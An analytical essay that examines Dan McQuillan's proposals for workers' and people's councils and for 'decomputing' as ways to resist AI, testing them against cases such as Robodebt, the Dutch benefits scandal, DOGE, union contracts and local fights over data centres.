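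The scheme began in 2015. In 2017 members of an administrative tribunal ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. Each ruling settled only one claimant's case, and the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid then brought a case for Deanna Amato, a claimant, and in November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that month, and in 2020 it agreed to refund about A$720 million.

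Campaigners collected claimants' stories and showed how many people Robodebt had hurt. But the public inquiry that McQuillan also credits with halting the scheme, if he means the royal commission, began in 2022, long after the government had given way in court. Robodebt supports the weak reading, because the law worked but took four years. It also shows a gap in the AI Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Bryson had argued in 2022 against defining AI so narrowly.

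The Dutch childcare benefits scandal reflects much worse on the courts. The tax authority treated small paperwork errors as grounds to reclaim a whole year's benefit, which could be tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff should check, and the model counted lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor. The authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents, and some lost their homes.

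Parents appealed, but the Council of State, the country's highest court for such cases, upheld the harsh repayment rule until October 2019. A lawyer for some of the parents, journalists and two persistent members of parliament exposed the scandal. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry found that ministers, officials, parliament and the administrative courts had all failed, and the government resigned the next month. The case fits the strong reading for the years in which judges endorsed the injustice, but as a whole it fits the weak one, because the court reversed itself and parliament helped expose the failures.

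McQuillan writes that listening to those affected could have prevented both scandals, but this is true only if listening includes a duty to act on what people say. Anyone with irregular work could have told the Australian government that pay varies from one fortnight to the next. Yet officials in both countries did hear complaints. The national ombudsmen of Australia and the Netherlands both published critical reports in 2017, and Australian government lawyers had warned about income averaging as early as 2014. Officials carried on despite these warnings because nobody with the power to stop them did so.

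### DOGE and the data that courts could not recover

McQuillan's own example of legal checks failing is DOGE, which Elon Musk led in the first months of Donald Trump's second term. He describes how its staff used a language model to review 76,000 contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs and told it to mark those for diversity programmes as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. He is more concerned that DOGE pooled personal data that agencies had kept separate to prevent abuse, and that "court orders seem unable to undo" this.

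Courts acted quickly at first. In February 2025 a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked DOGE from the Treasury's payment systems the day after a group of states sued, although another judge later let trained staff back in. In March two unions and a retirees' group won an order against DOGE's access to data at the Social Security Administration, which holds records on almost every American. The order barred DOGE staff from records that identified individuals and required them to delete what they had already obtained. In June the Supreme Court suspended the order while the case continued, with three justices dissenting.

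A judge did try to undo the pooling, but a higher court stopped her. That August, the agency's chief data officer alleged that DOGE staff had copied the records of more than 300 million people to an insecure cloud server. In January 2026, the government admitted in the same lawsuit that DOGE staff had shared Social Security data through an outside server the agency had not approved.

The DOGE case comes closest to the strong reading, because the government itself was accused of breaking the rules and the highest court let it continue. Still, the unions' lawsuit produced an admission that might otherwise never have become public. The nature of data also explains some of the failure. Australia could refund an unlawful debt years later, but nobody can be sure that every copy of a database has been deleted, so a remedy for this kind of harm has to come before the data is copied.

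## What does he want in place of top-down governance?

McQuillan wants people to have a say, through their own workers' councils and people's councils, before an institution installs a system. He has since combined these councils with his strategy of decomputing.

### Who sits on a council, and why

A workers' council is made up of the people in a workplace, and a people's council is made up of people a system affects elsewhere, such as tenants or benefit claimants. Everyone at a meeting has an equal say, as in the popular assembly of ancient Athens, which McQuillan took as a model in 2018. Councils that face similar systems would send deputies to a regional council and could recall a deputy who stopped representing them. In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* he suggests starting from existing "union branches, parent-teacher associations or activist groups".

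He says less about what a council would do at its meetings. *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI* describes councils as "ways of generating the difficult questions about AI", including whether a workplace or town needs the system at all. He gives no rules for membership or settling disagreements. In *Resisting AI ft. Dan McQuillan* (2022), Andrus and tang admired the book but found its paths forward "vaguer than we had both hoped".

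A school protest gives some idea of what he has in mind. In *Labour's AI Action Plan* he describes pupils who rebelled against a "personalised learning" platform backed by Facebook's non-profit arm. They wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that it removed much of the discussion and teacher support they needed to think critically. The pupils who wrote the letter went to a school in Brooklyn, not California as McQuillan says. He also says they got rid of the platform, but in 2018 the school dropped it for its two oldest year groups and kept it for the younger ones.

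McQuillan trusts such people over experts because of standpoint theory, a feminist account of knowledge. It holds that people's social position affects what they notice, and that those at the bottom of an institution often understand parts of it that its managers miss. In his chapter *Artificial Intelligence*, he gives the example of Singapore's Covid-19 contact-tracing app. Experts rated the app highly, but the virus spread in crowded hostels that housed thousands of migrant workers. The government had overlooked these workers, who could have pointed out the problem.

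The same chapter borrows the idea of an "extended peer community" from the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz. They argued that when facts are uncertain and the stakes are high, whistleblowers, journalists and the wider community should join scientists in reviewing the evidence. McQuillan gives this role to the people's council. He does not want the council to replace science. The hostel residents, for example, could not have worked out how the virus travelled through the air.

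He also relies on the ethics of care, which judges an action by how it treats people who depend on one another. On this view, we should first ask whether an AI system will add to somebody's burden of care or make neglect worse. Suppose a hospital's software correctly identifies patients who can go home a day early. Sending one of them home frees a bed, but his daughter loses a day's pay to look after him. Her loss wouldn't appear in any measure of the software's accuracy, but she could raise it at a council.

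Attending would also take free time. The Orwell Society's reviewer recalled that full-time work and raising a family had left "little time to be an active citizen". This objection is awkward for McQuillan because carers, whose knowledge he values most, are also the least able to attend.

### From contesting scores to refusing AI

In 2018 McQuillan did not think machine learning was inherently bad, and he hoped councils would make it ethical by letting people dispute its judgements. One of his precedents was the patients' council in psychiatric care. These councils got professionals to consider patients' own accounts of their illness, but the professionals still made the decisions.

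Three years later he still wanted to reclaim the technology. In *Post-Humanism, Mutual Aid*, McQuillan (2021) set out to change AI "from paranoid targeting to prefigurative relationality", meaning that institutions should stop picking out risky individuals and improve the conditions that people share. For example, instead of software that predicts which parents will abuse their children, he proposes spending the money on reducing poverty and on drug treatment. That may well be the better policy, but it contains no AI, so it is hard to see how this reclaims the technology.

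The 2022 book, *Resisting AI*, keeps some of this hope. Goldsmiths' page on it says people's councils can "not only resist AI but radically restructure it". By 2025 the emphasis had shifted to using councils to "collectivize the refusal of AI" and develop counterpower, an organised capacity to refuse or redirect what states and companies impose. McQuillan thought generative AI and the rise of the far right had brought the danger closer than he expected when he wrote the book.

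The change makes the councils' task harder. Contesting a score requires an institution that is willing to listen, but to refuse the whole system, a council needs some way to stop an institution that won't listen.

McQuillan also wants action to be prefigurative, meaning that people should already practise the social relations they hope to bring about. A movement for direct democracy should therefore make its own decisions democratically, even if a small leadership could act faster. His reasons are partly practical. He argues that AI is so entangled with energy, war and trade that nobody can plan the whole route to a better society, so people should keep each step consistent with their values. He concedes that the process will be "imperfect and iterative".

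### Are these just citizens' juries?

Governments and universities already invite small groups of citizens to discuss AI. In his book, McQuillan regards these citizens' juries as a watered-down form of participation and distinguishes them from councils. Yet Computer Weekly reported in 2023 that he advocated "citizen assemblies or juries" to control AI in areas such as housing and welfare. The phrase is the interviewer's and may be loose. According to the same passage, the assemblies would challenge AI "in lieu of formal state enforcement", which is much more than juries usually do.

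The important difference between a citizens' jury and McQuillan's kind of council is who sets the question. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* (2026) describes a jury of Brussels residents whom researchers asked about an AI system for distributing scarce electricity during brownouts, and presents the jury as a way to bring participation and local knowledge into AI ethics. McQuillan's kind of council could reject that question and ask why there was a shortage, or whether data centres should lose power before homes do.

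The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises small deliberative bodies for suggesting that "we can have democracy without politics". McQuillan's councils avoid this criticism because they openly take sides. But organisers usually choose jurors by lot, and so hear from people who would never volunteer, while a council attracts people who already care about the issue. Its members may therefore overestimate how much they know about everybody else.

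### Decomputing

*Public policymaking* defines decomputing as reducing dependence on large-scale computing, involving affected communities as much as possible, and recognising that calculation cannot replace judgement. At a workshop in Malmö, McQuillan described it more bluntly as "a logic for resisting datacentres", according to HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024). In 2025 he also proposed alternatives to the data centres, such as renewable energy cooperatives and social care based on mutual aid.

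McQuillan's 2026 work places this within a larger transition to a different economy. *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* takes the term "interregnum" from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used it for a period in which an old order is dying and a new one cannot yet be born. The paper presents decomputing as a way through this period, drawing on degrowth, conviviality and "deautomatisation", and ends with a politics of "reciprocity" that puts care and sustainability first. *Beyond AI*, from September, has the subtitle *Infrastructuring the Common Good*, a phrase that also appears in the April paper.

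Degrowth is the view that rich societies should stop treating a rising GDP as their goal. McQuillan says it means changing economic activity to serve social and environmental needs, for instance through local production, rather than "stunting" it. Conviviality comes from the social critic Ivan Illich, who called a tool convivial if people could use it freely for their own purposes. Illich argued that beyond a certain scale tools start to defeat their purpose. In the 1970s he calculated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year driving his car, looking after it and earning the money to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles, which is less than five miles an hour.

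Illich wanted research that could detect this turning point early. Andrea Vetter, a German degrowth researcher, later developed a matrix for assessing technologies on five dimensions, from their raw materials through to the infrastructure they need. McQuillan wants councils to apply her questions in a "rigorous and militant" way. Here is how a council might apply them to software that captions speech for a deaf student:

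| Dimension | Question | Captioning software |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | How does it affect relations between people? | She can join any conversation |
| Accessibility | Who can make it and use it? | Anyone can use it, but few companies can build it |
| Adaptability | Can users change or repair it? | She cannot correct its mistakes with her friends' names |
| Bio-interaction | How does it affect living things? | The data centre needs electricity and water |
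| Appropriateness | Does the effort suit the purpose? | A smaller model on her phone might do |

The questions are useful, and the last one suggests an improvement that a bias audit would miss. But the answers conflict, and the matrix provides no way to weigh the student's conversations against the water. She could still lose her captions in a democratic vote if her neighbours outvoted her.

McQuillan thinks people can resist AI most effectively at data centres. AI companies need enormous scale, which requires buildings in particular places with large supplies of power and water. Blocking a data centre therefore limits AI itself, and if local people do it through their own assembly, they also take back a decision that somebody distant was making for them. He thinks appeals to the authorities achieve neither. In the Computer Weekly interview, he recommended direct action against data centres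 in areas short of water, and workplace occupations if necessary.

### The Lucas Plan and the factory in Florence

McQuillan's favourite precedent comes from Lucas Aerospace, a British manufacturer that did about half its business with the military. When thousands of jobs came under threat in the 1970s, shop stewards (elected union representatives) formed a committee across the company's sites and asked their colleagues what else they could make. This led to the Lucas Plan of January 1976, which listed about 150 products, including kidney dialysis machines, heat pumps and hybrid engines.

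Lucas's management rejected the plan. The Labour government would not force the company to negotiate, and national union leaders gave the unofficial committee little support. In 1981 Lucas dismissed Mike Cooley, one of the plan's leading authors. McQuillan rightly points out that many of the ideas have since become mainstream technology, but other companies made that happen. The plan is good evidence that workers can see possibilities their managers miss, and its rejection is evidence that a company can ignore them.

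His present-day example is a factory near Florence that made axle parts. Its owner, GKN, belonged to the British investment company Melrose. In July 2021 Melrose dismissed all 422 workers by email, and they occupied the plant. The metalworkers' union sued, and that September a court cancelled the dismissals because the company had bypassed the union. A new owner promised to restart production but never did. The workers then set up a cooperative to make cargo bikes and solar panels, and supporters pledged more than €1 million. In December 2024 the region of Tuscany passed a law enabling a public consortium to take over industrial sites like this one.

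McQuillan's 2025 claim that the occupation "has socialized the switch" to the new products was premature. The remaining workers lost their jobs that spring, and the factory had still not reopened at the end of the year. The occupation did keep the machines in place and the campaign going for over four years, which few petitions could have done. But the workers needed a court to cancel the dismissals, and their best hope of getting the building was a regional law.

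### A union contract on AI

In his review, Schneider called the recent record of such assemblies "tragically meager", especially against platforms and authoritarian states. He credited the closest thing to a major victory over corporate AI, the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, to "old-fashioned institutional unionism". Bailey and Mansouri (2025), who favour direct action, also cite the strike and say the studios agreed not to replace scriptwriting with AI. The contract was narrower. Studios may not treat AI output as a writer's work or force writers to use AI, but writers can use it if the company agrees.

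A later contract covers video game actors. Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, went on strike in July 2024, mainly over the use of AI to copy their voices and movements. They suspended the strike after almost 11 months and approved a new contract in July 2025 with 95% of the vote. It raised pay by about 15% immediately and by another 3% in each of the next three years. Companies must now get a performer's consent before making a digital replica and must disclose how they use it. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, so a company cannot simply replace strikers with their replicas.

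The contract gives performers some control over replicas rather than banning them, which is closer to McQuillan's position in 2018 than to his later demand for refusal. The pressure came from striking performers, as he would expect. But American labour law requires companies to bargain with a recognised union, and courts enforce the resulting contract. In May 2025 the union also complained to the federal labour board that a company had used AI for Darth Vader's voice in the game *Fortnite* without bargaining first.

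### A data centre outside Tucson

In June 2025 the elected board of Pima County, Arizona, voted 3–2 to sell 290 acres of desert for Project Blue, a data centre worth an estimated $3.6 billion. The developer wanted the neighbouring city of Tucson to annex the land so that the data centre could get city water. Residents formed a coalition and filled the public meetings, and in August the city council voted 7–0 against annexation.

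That was a victory for local organising, but the residents won it by appealing to an existing authority. It was also incomplete, because the city could withhold annexation and water but had no power over a project on county land. The developer came back with a design that used far less water and did not need the city. In December the state's utility commission approved an agreement to supply the project with electricity.

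Public bodies have been decisive elsewhere too. Bailey and Mansouri mention Mosacat, a community group in Chile that campaigned against a data centre because of the water it would use. Google, the developer, agreed to start again with a new design in 2024, after an environmental court partly overturned the project's permit. They also praise activists in San Francisco who disabled driverless cars by placing traffic cones on them. Regulators let the companies expand anyway. Cruise, one of those companies, left the streets in October 2023, when the state suspended its permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

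Bella Caledonia's *The AI Backlash Is Real. And It's Winning* (2026) argues that fifty local refusals could be enough to burst the AI bubble, because the data centres must be built within two years. The refusals would come from local authorities and from Scotland's community councils, which planning authorities must consult by law. Even a delay like Tucson's hurts the industry if sites are scarce, but otherwise a refusal may just move the data centre to a town with fewer organisers.

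### Who would make a company obey?

McQuillan addressed doubts about whether people would take part when he told Computer Weekly that many find it hard to believe in cooperation because they have never had "positive experiences of real alternatives". He also said that people's ideas change through action. The Florence workers' experience supports this, since their fight over dismissals became a plan for green industry. This explains how a council might gain members and confidence, but not why a company would obey it.

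Workers can apply pressure by stopping work. Claimants have no similar power over a welfare office, because they depend on it more than it depends on them. A people's council of claimants would have to win over the office's staff, embarrass a minister or go to court. McQuillan also admires the Zapatistas in Mexico and the Kurdish-led region of Rojava in Syria. Assemblies have governed whole territories in both places, but both movements also had armed forces.

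Large systems such as electricity grids pose a further difficulty, because separate assemblies cannot each run their own part as they please. McQuillan accepts that local decisions need coordination over larger areas, and recommends the ideas of Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who thought organisations should nest small self-governing units inside larger ones. Beer's most famous project, Cybersyn, was a network he built for Chile's national government in the early 1970s to coordinate the country's industry.

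Local power can also serve people McQuillan opposes. In August 2025, after weeks of protest outside a hotel in Epping, near London, the district council won a court order under planning law to stop the hotel housing asylum seekers. Appeal judges overturned the order ten days later. McQuillan would say a proper council starts from the people at the margins, in this case the asylum seekers. But if their neighbours outnumber them at the meeting, they need a right that a majority vote cannot remove.

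Some writers close to McQuillan's position want councils to have official standing. An essay on "AI countergovernance" at MR Online defines the term, following the political scientist Rikki Dean, as citizen opposition with "a direct and formal relation to power". German works councils, which employees elect, already have such a relation. An employer who wants to install technology that can monitor staff must get the works council's agreement, and if they cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. But in 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a works council could not block an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. The law also gives no such veto to people outside the workplace whom the technology scores.
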